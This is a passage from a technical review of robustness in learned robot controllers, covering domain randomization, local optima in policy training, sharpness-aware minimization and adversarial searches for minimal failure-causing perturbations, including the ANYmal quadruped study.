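| Hopper, linear, return only | 3,450 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| Walker, linear, return only | 5,265 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| Humanoid, SIMBICON, return only | 6,315 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Humanoid, SIMBICON, robustness required | 6,027 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Humanoid, SIMBICON, robustness required | 5,624 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

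Of the 17 programs designed only for speed and return, 16 failed every run with weaker motors, so overfitting to the simulator is not limited to neural networks. A structured design does not prevent it either, since SIMBICON appears among both the most brittle and the most robust programs. When the task also required robustness, two of nine sessions produced humanoid programs that were robust and matched the reference controller's return of 5,579.

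Wei and colleagues also trained networks with domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physics during training. On the walker, the randomized controller passed the robustness test, but with a lower return. On the hopper, it passed none of the tests, even after two million training steps. On the humanoid, it passed the robustness test at walking pace but failed the task that combined robustness with speed and full return. The ordinary humanoid network was guaranteed to pass that combined task, because Wei and colleagues included only perturbations it could already handle. So the task shows a drawback of randomization more than a general weakness of learned controllers.

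The result reversed for pushes of 100 newtons. A network trained with randomized physics, pushes, noise and delay succeeded in 95 percent of runs, compared with 67.5 percent for the best agent-written program. No controller passed when the test combined these pushes with changed physics, noise and delay. Each reference result comes from a single trained network, so another training run might change some of these comparisons.

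The agents' sessions also show the selection effect. Agents could test their programs on five visible seeds before submitting. Of the 115 sessions that failed, 42 had reached the 90 percent mark on those seeds, which requires passing all five. A controller with a true success rate of 80 percent passes all five about a third of the time, so an agent that tries several such programs is quite likely to find one that looks ready.

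### How domain randomization works

To use domain randomization, an engineer lists the uncertain quantities in the simulator, such as masses, friction, motor strength, delays and sensor noise, and gives each a range. The simulator draws new values at the start of each episode. The controller usually does not observe these values. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the return, then the next episode starts with another draw. As *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, this maximizes an average over the whole family of simulated plants:

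J(θ) = E_ξ[J(θ, ξ)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, ξ for the values drawn, and J(θ, ξ) for the expected return with those values.

In the running example, if half of the episodes have no delay and half have a one-step delay, the average cost after a push for u = −kx is lowest at k = 0.59, almost exactly the gain used throughout. If the real loop has no delay, this controller's cost is 1.35 instead of the best possible 1. If the episodes are split equally between no delay, a one-step delay and a two-step delay, the best gain falls to 0.39 and the cost without delay rises to 2.02. The controller then copes with a two-step delay but corrects every deviation more slowly.

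Training with randomization has helped controllers work on real machines. Muratore and colleagues tested controllers on a plate that balances a ball and a cart that balances a pole. Controllers trained on a single model solved both tasks in simulation but succeeded in only 2 of 40 trials with the real ball and none of 10 with the real pole. Those trained with randomization succeeded in most cases. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a controller trained without randomization or noise rode nearly as fast as the others in simulation, but on the real robot such controllers vibrated strongly and fell immediately.

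### The cost of a wider range

In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) measured the benefits and drawbacks of randomization on racing drones. They multiplied each parameter of the drone model by a random factor, for example between 0.9 and 1.1 for 10 percent randomization. The table gives the average reward over three flights of their smaller drone and over simulated flights from the same starting conditions.

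| Randomization | Simulated flight | Real flight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9 | 8.1 |
| 10 percent | 78.0 | 59.7 |
| 20 percent | 69.7 | 55.6 |
| 30 percent | 60.6 | 53.6 |

The controller that scored highest in simulation was by far the worst in real flight. Increasing randomization from zero to 10 percent closed most of the gap between simulated and real scores by raising the real score. Beyond 10 percent, both scores fell, and the gap narrowed only because the simulated score fell faster. Once the randomization range was wide enough for the drone to fly the course, widening it further only made the drone slower. Controllers trained for the small drone, even with 30 percent randomization, crashed in almost every simulated flight of a larger one. A controller trained on ranges that covered both drones could fly either, but its average real reward on the small one was only 49.3.

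The best width for the randomization range depends on the machine and on how well engineers know it. For a humanoid in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), the error in forward speed was 0.35 meters per second with a narrow range, 0.20 with a medium one and 0.27 with a wide one. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found the same tendency in simulated tasks, where narrow randomization often worked better than no randomization, but broader ranges could reduce the gain.

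Which parameters are randomized also matters. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied what lets learned drone controllers work on real hardware. They found that randomizing a drone's mass and inertia made its controller worse, because engineers can measure both accurately and the variation only made training harder. Randomizing the thrust coefficient, to which flight is very sensitive, helped considerably. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises engineers who need precision to measure the important dynamics first and then randomize the remaining uncertainty.

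Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) go further in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, writing that randomization has given way to careful measurement because too much of it makes controllers overcautious. That may be true of teams with a thoroughly measured humanoid like theirs. But the bicycle, the fish and the racing drones all relied on randomization, and the fish's designers combined it with measurement.

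### Average and worst-case training

Because domain randomization maximizes an average, it can produce a controller that performs poorly on rare plants. If one episode in ten of the running example has the one-step delay, the gain that minimizes the average cost rises from 0.59 to about 0.73, and the cost with the delay rises from 2.9 to 3.6. Minimizing the worst-case cost over the two delays gives a gain of 0.52 however rare the delay is. A good average return therefore does not guarantee good performance on any particular plant in the range. An adversary can often find perturbations that make a controller trained this way fail.

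Safety limits make the problem worse. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs an example in which every simulator can be arbitrarily close to the real plant, yet the controller with the best average return still breaks a safety limit on the real plant. The simulators slightly underestimate the risk of the highest-reward action, so it appears safe, and nothing in training rewards leaving a margin.

Several variants put more weight on bad cases. According to the review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), EPOpt optimizes the controller's average performance on the simulated plants where it does worst, and robust adversarial reinforcement learning trains a second network to apply destabilizing forces. The review concludes that this caution is useful when the real plant is unknown and failure would be serious, but otherwise reduces performance needlessly. In the tests by Muratore and colleagues, EPOpt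 performed somewhat worse on the nominal plant but better on difficult ones, such as those with little friction.

Other variants change how training uses the range. Automatic domain randomization widens it as the controller improves, and OpenAI used this to train a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. Muratore and colleagues train on more and more simulated plants until a statistical test suggests that the controller has little performance left to gain on new ones. The humanoid study named above perturbs the joint torques during training.

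For linear plants with quadratic costs, the choice between average and worst-case design depends partly on how much data engineers have about the plant. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proves that, with a suitable sampling distribution, domain randomization approaches the optimal cost at the best possible rate as data increase. The paper's bound for worst-case robust control is weaker, but robust control can stabilize the plant from a rougher estimate, so it is more attractive when data are scarce.

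Emphasizing bad cases can also make results worse. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026) compared scoring plans for a block-pushing task by their average, worst or best cost across several randomized simulators. Scoring by the worst cost generally gave the poorest results, and scoring by the best cost gave the best or nearly the best. The paper's explanation is that randomization changes how the cost depends on the action, and scoring by the best cost can widen the basin around a good solution, which makes the solution easier to find. In other cases, the same score can hide the true minimum.

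## Local optima in controller training

Reinforcement learning rarely searches all possible controllers. A gradient method estimates how the return changes with each weight, adjusts all the weights slightly to raise the return, and repeats. It stalls at a stationary point, where the slope is zero in every direction. If no nearby set of weights has a higher return, the point is a local optimum, even if a much better controller exists elsewhere.

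A local optimum can be poor, with a return well below what other weights would give, or good but narrow, so that a small shift in the weights sharply lowers the return. A low score in the simulator may reveal a poor optimum, but a narrow one scores well until something changes.

### Two good networks with a bad one between them

A cost function is convex if the cost midway between any two points is never higher than the average of their two costs. Convex functions have no poor local optima. Controller training is not convex, even in the running example. Swapping the hidden units of the two-unit network that computes −0.6x, along with their weights, gives the same controller. Averaging the original and swapped networks weight by weight makes every weight zero, so the averaged network does nothing and x grows by 10 percent a step. The loop is unstable along the middle 41 percent of the straight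 line between the two networks.

This symmetry does no harm by itself, because the two optima are equally good. Trouble starts when the optima differ.

### A tall narrow peak and a lower broad one

Suppose the return depends on a single weight θ and has two bell-shaped peaks. One reaches 100 at θ = 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.05. The other reaches only 80, at θ = 3, but its standard deviation is 0.5.

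| | Narrow peak | Broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| Return at the top | 100 | 80 |
| Return with the weight off by 0.1 | 13.5 | 78.4 |
| Average return under random weight noise of 0.1 | 44.7 | 78.4 |

A gradient method climbs the narrow peak if its starting weight is below about 1.2 and the broad peak if it is above. The random seed sets the starting weight, so it determines which controller training produces. An engineer who trains both and compares their returns without weight noise will keep the controller from the narrow peak, although the one from the broad peak is better on average once the noise exceeds 0.038.

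### When gradient training finds the best controller

For one classical problem, poor optima do not exist. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, studied controllers of the form u = −Kx, where K is a matrix of gains. The problem is not convex. With three or more state variables, two gain matrices can each have a finite cost while their average has an infinite one. But the cost C obeys an inequality called gradient domination:

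C(K) − C(K*) ≤ λ‖∇C(K)‖²

Here K* is the best gain matrix, ∇C(K) is the slope of the cost and λ is a constant that depends on the problem. Wherever the slope is zero, the cost equals the optimal cost. In the running example, where the cost is the sum of squared deviations after a push to x = 1, the inequality holds with λ = 1/4 for every stabilizing gain.

The result requires a linear plant, a quadratic cost and measurement of the full state. Training must also start from a gain that already stabilizes the plant, because otherwise the cost is infinite and has no slope to follow. The starting states must vary in every direction, or the slope can be zero while some gains are still wrong, much as demonstrations with p = 0 left the response to p undetermined. Fazel and colleagues also prove convergence when the algorithm estimates the slope from simulated runs, without a model. *Policy Gradient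 Converges to the Globally Optimal Policy for Nearly Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2023) extends global convergence to problems close to this one.

### Stabilizing controllers in separate regions

With full state measurement and no restriction on the gains, the stabilizing gains form one connected region. But Feng and Lavaei showed in 2019 that when the gains must follow a fixed structure, for example when each motor may respond only to its own sensor, the number of separate regions can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. *On Topological and Metrical Properties of Stabilizing Feedback Gains* (2019) reviews this result and adds that the region can also split when the controller measures only part of the state, even with a single input and a single output. A gradient method that takes small steps cannot cross the unstable gap between two regions.

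Zheng and Tang (2026), in *No Spurious Local Minima in Full-Order Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, give an example with an undamped oscillator. The plant has two state variables. The controller measures one of them, y, and remembers a single number ξ:

dξ/dt = aξ + by, u = cξ

The loop is stable if a is below −1 and the product bc is negative, or if a lies between −1 and 0 and bc lies between 0 and −a. The lowest cost is 7.44 in the first region and 17.97 in the second. Small-step training that starts in the second region cannot reach a cost below 17.97, which is about 2.4 times the lowest cost in the first.

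### Saddle points in LQG control

Local optima are less of a problem if the controller can remember as many numbers as the plant has state variables, as the optimal LQG controller does. Zheng, Tang and Li (2021), in *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control*, proved that the stabilizing controllers then form at most two separate regions. The regions are equivalent, so training can start in either one. They also proved that a stationary point can be worse than optimal only if part of the controller's memory is idle, meaning it either receives nothing from the measurements or has no effect on the action.

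Earlier work left open whether a suboptimal stationary point could be a local optimum and trap the search. Zheng and Tang proved that it cannot, because every such point is a saddle, from which the cost falls in some directions and rises in others.

A plant with growth factor 0.9 and a controller with one linear hidden unit, u = −wvx, give a simple example of a saddle. When w and v are both zero, the cost after a push to x = 1 is 5.26. Changing only one weight leaves the action at zero, so the slope is zero. Raising both weights until wv = 0.9 lowers the cost to 1. A gradient method never moves if it starts exactly at the saddle, and moves slowly at first if it starts nearby.

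*Escaping High-order Saddles in Policy Optimization for Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* (2022) notes that plain policy gradient can get stuck around high-order saddles and adds perturbations to escape them. Zheng and Tang strengthen the method by replacing the controller's idle memory with a separate state that decays at a randomly chosen rate. This leaves the controller's behavior unchanged but, with probability one, exposes a direction in which the cost curves downward.

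These results apply to linear plants with quadratic costs and do not guarantee that a gradient method converges. Zheng, Tang and Li show that a sequence of controllers can approach the edge of the stabilizing region while their costs stay finite, so a falling cost does not keep the search away from instability.

Reaching the global optimum does not make a controller robust, because that optimum can be extremely narrow. Doyle's counterexample meets the conditions of the 2026 theorem, so all its local optima are global, yet a tiny increase in the controller's output weights can destabilize the loop.

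### Noisy neighborhoods in deep reinforcement learning

None of these theorems covers a neural network that makes a robot walk. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) tested such networks on simulated robots, using three common training algorithms (PPO, TD3 and SAC) with 20 seeds each and saving ten versions of the network per run. For each of these 600 controllers, they computed 1,000 alternative next training updates, applied each separately to the same weights, and ran the resulting controller for 1,000 steps. The robot, the controller and the starting state involved no randomness, so any spread in the returns came from the update alone.

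Many controllers lost at least half of their usual return after some of the updates, in the worse cases after roughly 10 percent of them. Controllers with the same average return differed greatly in how often this happened. The failing versions generally collected reward at almost the same rate as the successful ones until a sudden misstep, after which the two-legged walker fell and HalfCheetah got stuck. In one comparison of two hopper controllers with similar returns, the fragile one used a curved gait that was sometimes faster, and the stable one hopped upright.

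Rahn and colleagues also tested mixtures of the weights of two trained controllers. For each robot, they drew 500 pairs of controllers from the same run and 500 from different runs, and tested 100 mixtures of each pair. They counted a collapse when a mixture's return fell below a tenth of the weaker controller's. Collapses were rare for pairs from the same run, even in examples where more than 100,000 updates separated the two controllers. For pairs from different runs, a wide range of mixtures often had very low returns.

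Each training run may specialize in its own family of behaviors, but the valleys between networks from different runs are not enough to show this. Swapping two hidden units in a network produces the same kind of valley between the original and the altered copy, even though the two behave identically.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) plotted the landscape for several simulated robots and found almost round peaks around trained networks, with far fewer competing optima than when optimizing a fixed sequence of motor torques. Such plots show only a few directions among thousands, though, and a coarse plot can miss narrow drops.

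### Chaotic plants

In some plants, the return may have no slope to follow. Reinforcement learning algorithms often discount the future, so each step counts γ times as much as the one before. Suppose the state stays within fixed limits but small differences in it grow by 10 percent a step. A difference of one millionth then takes 145 steps to grow to full size. With γ = 0.99, the steps after that still carry 23 percent of the total weight. A difference a million times smaller takes 290 steps, after which 5 percent of the weight remains. Shrinking a change in the controller therefore shrinks its effect on the return far less. With γ = 0.9, the weight left after 145 steps is smaller than one millionth, and the problem disappears.

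*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) proves more generally that the return may not be differentiable in the controller's weights if the plant's Lyapunov exponent λ exceeds −ln γ, where γ is the discount factor. Small differences in the plant's state grow like e^(λt), so for γ = 0.99, growth of about 1 percent a step is enough. Changing the weights by δ may then change the return in proportion to δ^α, where α = −ln γ/λ is less than 1.

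To test this, they drew random weights for small networks and measured how the return varied near those weights. On a pendulum, the return was smooth. On the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, they estimated α at 0.43, so making a change in the weights 100 times smaller reduces its effect on the return only about sevenfold. On the hopper, the return was nearly a straight line for γ = 0.8 and looked jagged for γ = 0.99.

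These experiments used untrained networks, so their results apply more to the start of training than to its end. Once a controller brings the plant to rest, its exponent is negative and the result no longer applies. The result also requires an infinite horizon. Over a finite episode with smooth physics, the return always has a slope, although it may be too steep to be useful. The return may not have a slope when the plant touches the ground, because simulators often treat contact as abrupt.

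### Restarts and averaging

The simplest remedy for a poor optimum is to train again from different initial weights. If one start in five leads to a good controller, ten starts have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one. Restarts are less useful when the good region is one of exponentially many. They also don't address narrow optima if the engineer selects the run with the highest nominal return, and this choice is subject to the selection bias described earlier. The restarted controllers need to be compared under perturbation.

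Another approach is to maximize the average return over random changes to the weights. Evolution strategies do this by adding random noise to the weights many times, scoring each noisy network, and moving the weights toward the versions that scored well. As Fazel and colleagues explain, this follows the slope of a smoothed return, even where the original return has no usable slope. In the two-peak example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes the broad peak the higher one, but both peaks remain, so a search that starts on the narrow peak stays there. With a standard deviation of 1, only one peak remains, close to θ = 3. In a large network, however, noise strong enough to merge the peaks may make every noisy controller fail.

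*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compared evolution strategies with policy gradients on a simulated humanoid. Networks trained with evolution strategies tolerated random weight changes much better than those trained with policy gradients. This confirms that evolution strategies find broader optima, but changing the weights does not test whether a controller can handle a heavier robot or a slippery floor.

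Randomness in the actions can also smooth the landscape. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) found that training on a small grid world was difficult even with the exact gradient, and that rewarding more random actions led to better solutions.

Rahn and colleagues tried a more direct remedy. Before accepting an update, they estimated the returns that further updates would produce and rejected the update if the worst of these returns had become too low. After 40 updates, this had reduced the risk of sudden failure more than ordinary training had. But every decision requires many simulated episodes. *Moments Matter* (2026) describes this direct estimate as computationally intensive and proposes a substitute that requires less computation.

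### Sharpness-aware training

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) optimizes for the worst small weight change instead of the average one. At each update, it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that lowers the return fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. In the two-peak example with ρ = 0.1, the worst return is 13.5 around the narrow peak and 78.4 around the broad one, so SAM would favor the broad peak.

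Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, added SAM to PPO. In a navigation task, ordinary PPO took the shortest route through a narrow gap between obstacles, while the SAM version kept a safer distance. They then trained both on three simulated robots without perturbations, using five seeds each, and tested them with noisy actions, a heavier torso and lower friction. The table gives the average return before and after each change.

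| Test | Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action noise of 0.2 | PPO | 4,758 → 1,469 | 3,217 → 1,467 | 4,883 → 607 |
| | PPO with SAM | 6,523 → 4,949 | 3,766 → 2,312 | 5,129 → 2,033 |
| Torso 20 percent heavier | PPO | 4,837 → 3,865 | 3,215 → 1,556 | 4,957 → 782 |
| | PPO with SAM | 6,562 → 6,210 | 3,499 → 3,508 | 5,205 → 5,284 |
| Friction 12 percent lower | PPO | 4,723 → 4,774 | 3,075 → 1,580 | 4,996 → 4,756 |
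| | PPO with SAM | 6,562 → 6,539 | 3,500 → 2,728 | 5,073 → 5,134 |

The largest gain was on the walker with a heavier torso, where ordinary PPO lost 84 percent of its return and the SAM version lost nothing. Training against an adversary worked almost as well in that test, with a loss of about 1 percent, but took roughly four times as long on the hopper.

SAM is sensitive to ρ. On the hopper, 0.01 worked best, values of 0.005 and below gave little benefit, and 0.05 and above made training unstable. The SAM controllers also scored higher without any perturbation, so some of their advantage may come from better training in general. Lee and Yoon report similar gains with a second algorithm, TRPO, but the TRPO figures for mass and friction are identical to the PPO figures. This looks like a copying error, so those rows cannot count as a replication.

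### Does a flat optimum protect against physical changes?

Lee and Yoon measured flatness by the largest curvature of the return. SAM lowered this curvature from 15,193 to 276 on HalfCheetah and from 7,240 to 272 on the walker. On the hopper it fell only from 131 to 81, but the hopper still became much more robust to the heavier torso. With ordinary PPO, the hopper had by far the flattest optimum but lost half its return with a heavier torso, while HalfCheetah had the sharpest and lost a fifth. Curvatures on different robots are not strictly comparable, but these results give no evidence that flatness alone predicts robustness.

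Lee and Yoon argue that a small weight change shifts the controller's actions, so a return that stays high under all small weight changes also stays high under the resulting action shifts. This is correct for those particular shifts, but a single weight change alters the actions at all states in a coordinated way and cannot reproduce noise that varies independently from step to step. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restates the result with extra assumptions, one of which ensures that weight changes can shift the action in any direction at a given state. This does not solve the problem of independent noise. For changes in the plant itself, Lee and Yoon offer only what they call an informal link.

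The running example shows how this link can fail. With the sum of squared deviations as the cost, the optimal gain is 1.1, in the middle of the stable range from 0.1 to 2.1. Changing the gain by 0.1 raises the cost by 1 percent there, but by up to 17 percent at a gain of 0.6. By both measures, 1.1 is safer than 0.6. It does protect against an error in the plant's growth factor, because raising that factor by 0.1 has the same effect as lowering the gain by 0.1. But no change in the gain has the same effect as a delay, and, as noted earlier, a one-step delay destabilizes the loop at 1.1 but not at 0.6.

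Later papers have done little to settle the question. *Flat-RLVR* (2026), which is about training language models, cites Lee and Yoon for the connection between flatness and robustness. *Enhancing Robustness Of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption Via Sharpness-aware Minimization* (2025) applies SAM to corrupted training data, which is a different problem from a changed plant. The evidence that flatness protects against physical perturbations therefore comes mainly from one set of simulations, with no tests on real machines.

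Flatness also depends on how a network represents its controller. The networks u = −wvx with w = 1, v = 0.6 and with w = 10, v = 0.06 both compute u = −0.6x. Lowering v by 0.05 reduces the first network's gain to 0.55, which is harmless, but reduces the second's to 0.1, where the state no longer shrinks. With their original weights, the two networks respond identically to every sensor error, outside force and delay, although the second is at a much sharper optimum.

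## Searching for the smallest perturbation that causes failure

Neither a flat optimum nor a high average return shows how large a push or sensor error a controller can withstand. A more direct approach is to search for the smallest perturbation that makes the closed loop fail. The engineer first decides what counts as failure, such as a fall or a collision, and how fast a perturbation can realistically change. The minimum perturbation ε* is then the smallest ε for which some sequence δ(0), δ(1), …, δ(T) causes a failure while obeying

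|δ(t)| ≤ ε and |δ(t) − δ(t−1)| ≤ rε

where r limits the rate of change. If several kinds of perturbation act at once, ε can scale all their realistic ranges together.

In the running example, suppose the loop fails when |x| exceeds 1, and the sensor reading can be off by up to ε. Without delay, the most harmful error is constant. It drives x toward 1.2ε, so the smallest ε that causes failure is 0.83. With a one-step delay, a constant error still has to reach 0.83, but an error that reverses every four steps, in time with the loop's own oscillation, drives x to 2.55ε, so the minimum falls to 0.39. If the error cannot reverse that abruptly, the minimum lies between 0.39 and 0.83.

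Random testing is unlikely to find such sequences. In the loop without delay, a constant error of 0.85 pushes x past the limit in six steps. If each error is instead a random number between −0.85 and 0.85, x is past the limit on fewer than one step in 100 million.

A search that finds a failure shows that ε* is no larger than the perturbation it used. A smaller perturbation may also cause failure, and only a proof can rule that out. A small ε* can also result from limits on the actuator rather than a flaw in the controller. If the action in the running example cannot exceed 1, a steady force above 1 pushes the plant away from its target under any controller. Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, trained drone controllers in five simulated wind conditions, ranging from no wind to detailed atmospheric simulations. The maximum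 force of the drone's motors, rather than the realism of the training wind, limited the controllers' robustness.

### From gradient attacks to learned adversaries

Early searches perturbed the images that a controller sees, one step at a time. The fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel by ε in whichever direction makes the network's preferred action less likely:

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ)

J is a loss that rises as that action becomes less likely. Tiny shifts can have a large effect because there are so many pixels. A game-playing network that sees four frames of 84 by 84 pixels has 28,224 inputs. If its output were the sum of those inputs, shifting every input by 0.001 in the same direction would change the output by about 28, while shifts of the same size with random signs would typically change it by about 0.17.

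Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tested small changes to the input images on four Atari games and three training algorithms. In many cases, shifts of 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 cut the score by half or more. Perturbations computed on one network also lowered the scores of other networks trained for the same game, though by less. But a shift of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image. Storing the image in that format removes the shift, so a camera with 8-bit output could not pass it on to the controller.

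Later methods take several small gradient steps and recompute the gradient each time. They find stronger perturbations, but they are usually still optimized to disrupt the current action. In the delayed loop, a perturbation does harm by reversing the error at the right moments, and optimizing over one action at a time does not select for that timing.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to choose the perturbations. If the controller's weights are fixed, the controller and plant form an ordinary reinforcement learning environment for this adversary. The adversary observes the state and chooses a sensor error within a set limit, and its reward is the negative of the controller's. It can learn to choose errors that have little immediate effect but cause a failure later, and it doesn't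 need access to the controller's weights or gradients.

The table gives the average returns of ordinary controllers on four simulated robots under sensor errors of the same maximum size. In the third column of returns, the errors are chosen to change the current action as much as possible.

| Robot | No error | Random | Largest change in action | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 636 |
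| Walker | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,086 |
| Ant (four legs) | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 |

Random errors cost the ant only 7 percent of its return, but the learned adversary made it run backward.

The timing of errors seems to matter on legged robots. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacked two simulated quadrupeds with a method that concentrated the errors on body orientation and the front legs, in a pattern that repeated over time, perhaps in step with the gait. A gradient method spread its errors more evenly.

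Controllers without neural networks can also have this weakness. Zhang and colleagues used a small grid with a target and several traps to test a controller that looks up its action in a table. An adversary could repeatedly send it into a trap by shifting its observed position by one cell. A controller that remembered past observations avoided almost all of this harm.

### Falsification with temporal-logic scores

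Engineers who test cars and aircraft use a related method called falsification. They write a requirement in signal temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always within the first 20 seconds", and score each simulated run by how far it is from violating the requirement. They then search for inputs that lower the score, and a negative score means a violation.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The score is 120 minus the highest speed in that period. The search chooses seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds. Full throttle for only the first three settings gives a top speed of 119.6 and a score of 0.4. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2 and a score of −0.2, which is a failure.

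The score is the smallest margin at any time for a condition that must always hold, and the largest margin for one that must hold at least once. A near miss scores lower than a safe run, which gives the search a direction that a pass-or-fail result would not. The score is less helpful when it changes in jumps. Some of the car's requirements concern its gear, which takes only whole values, so the score can stay at 0.5 over many different inputs.

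Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model to propose the inputs. On six of 21 requirements, it found a failure in the first simulation every time, partly because it could infer what to try from names such as "throttle" and "speed". *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a search that also keeps inputs that exercise new parts of a network's behavior, so that it does not stay near one promising input.

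Falsification normally keeps the range of inputs fixed and looks for the worst run within it. To estimate the minimum perturbation, an engineer can repeat the search with smaller and smaller ranges until it no longer finds a failure.

### The ANYmal study

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, used learned adversaries on ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs about 50 kilograms. They began with a simple controller that makes the robot walk without seeing the terrain. In simulation, the robot walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 meters per second while the adversary pushed its body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis.

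Four standard push tests with the same force limits served as a comparison: a constant random push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, pushes of maximum strength in random directions at the same rate, and a random impact lasting 0.2 seconds. None of these tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, whereas the learned adversary made the robot fall every time.

They also asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple a simulated robot run by the simple controller. After learning the controls, each had five minutes to push it with a joystick and change its sideways and turning commands. Only three succeeded, and their robots stayed up for 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary limited to five changes a second, with no access to joint measurements, needed 1.38 seconds to topple the robot.

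A harder test was the controller that ANYmal had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in underground environments that its team won. This controller senses the terrain and rarely fails in the field. The adversary could combine three kinds of perturbation:

| Perturbation | Limit |
|---|---|
| Speed commands | 0.5 m/s in each direction; 0.5 rad/s for turning |
| Error in estimated orientation | 3 degrees about each axis |
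| Forces on the feet | 15 newtons |

Each value could change by at most a tenth of its limit every 0.02 seconds. Shi and colleagues also penalized large weights in the adversary's network, because the outputs of adversaries trained without this penalty switched abruptly between extremes, unlike real sensor errors.

No single kind of perturbation toppled the robot within these limits, but every combination of two kinds did, and so did all three together. Testing each kind separately would therefore have missed the weakness.

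On the real robot, they used only commands and orientation errors because they could not reproduce the simulated forces accurately. The robot stayed up with orientation errors of up to 2 degrees but lost its balance with errors of up to 3 degrees, both in simulation and on hardware. On hardware, an early stop prevented a damaging fall. During ordinary walking on a flat indoor floor, the robot's orientation estimate was sometimes off by almost 3 degrees, so errors of this size are realistic, although they would seldom occur in such a harmful sequence by chance.

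The threshold between 2 and 3 degrees applies only in combination with the harmful commands. It also comes from scaling down the errors in an existing attack, so an adversary trained specifically for a 2-degree limit might still have succeeded.

When the adversary could observe the terrain, it also learned to exploit it. In simulation, the adversary steered the robot to the edge of a staircase and turned it before making it fall. The same method toppled a simulated Unitree A1 robot run by a model predictive controller.

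### Why low reward did not mean a fall

Shi and colleagues first tried giving the adversary the negative of the controller's reward, as Zhang and colleagues had done. The robot never fell. The controller's reward included penalties for faults such as poor speed tracking and high torque, so a robot that walked badly could get a negative reward at every step, while a fall brought a reward of zero. Suppose the controller loses one point per step when the robot walks badly, and 500 steps remain. The adversary then gains 500 points by keeping the robot upright and walking badly, but none by making it fall.

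They therefore penalized the adversary for every step the robot stayed up. They also rewarded it for tilting or shaking the robot's body and for pushing joint torques past their limits, which gave it a signal to learn from before it caused any falls. Training took 240 iterations with the full reward, 650 without the tilting and shaking terms, and 720 without the torque term. Without the penalty for each step, training failed.

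The negative reward worked for Zhang and colleagues because their robots earned most of their reward by moving forward, so falling or reversing greatly reduced it. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also used it on a simulated quadruped, to limit reward design. It is a convenient default, but lowering the return may not produce the failure that matters.

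Shi and colleagues changed the weights of the reward terms and found other failures, including one in which the body hit a front leg and one that overloaded a knee motor.

### Repairing the controller

To repair the competition controller, Shi and colleagues continued its training in simulation and replaced the usual random perturbations with ones from the learned adversary 5 percent of the time. They kept this share low because a robot that falls too often in training can become overcautious.

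They then trained new adversaries against the repaired controller, but none succeeded, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot also withstood these attacks while an operator disturbed it further. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the robot quickly lost its balance with the original controller but recovered with the repaired one. The repair had little effect on ordinary walking. In simulation, the average error in speed changed by no more than 0.008 meters per second on any of four terrains.

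Shi and colleagues also used the minimum perturbation to compare training methods. They trained one controller without random pushes, one with them, and one with random pushes followed by adversarial fine-tuning. They then trained an adversary for each controller and reduced the permitted force until the robot no longer fell. Training with random pushes raised the minimum force needed to make the robot fall, and fine-tuning raised it further, especially on uneven ground.

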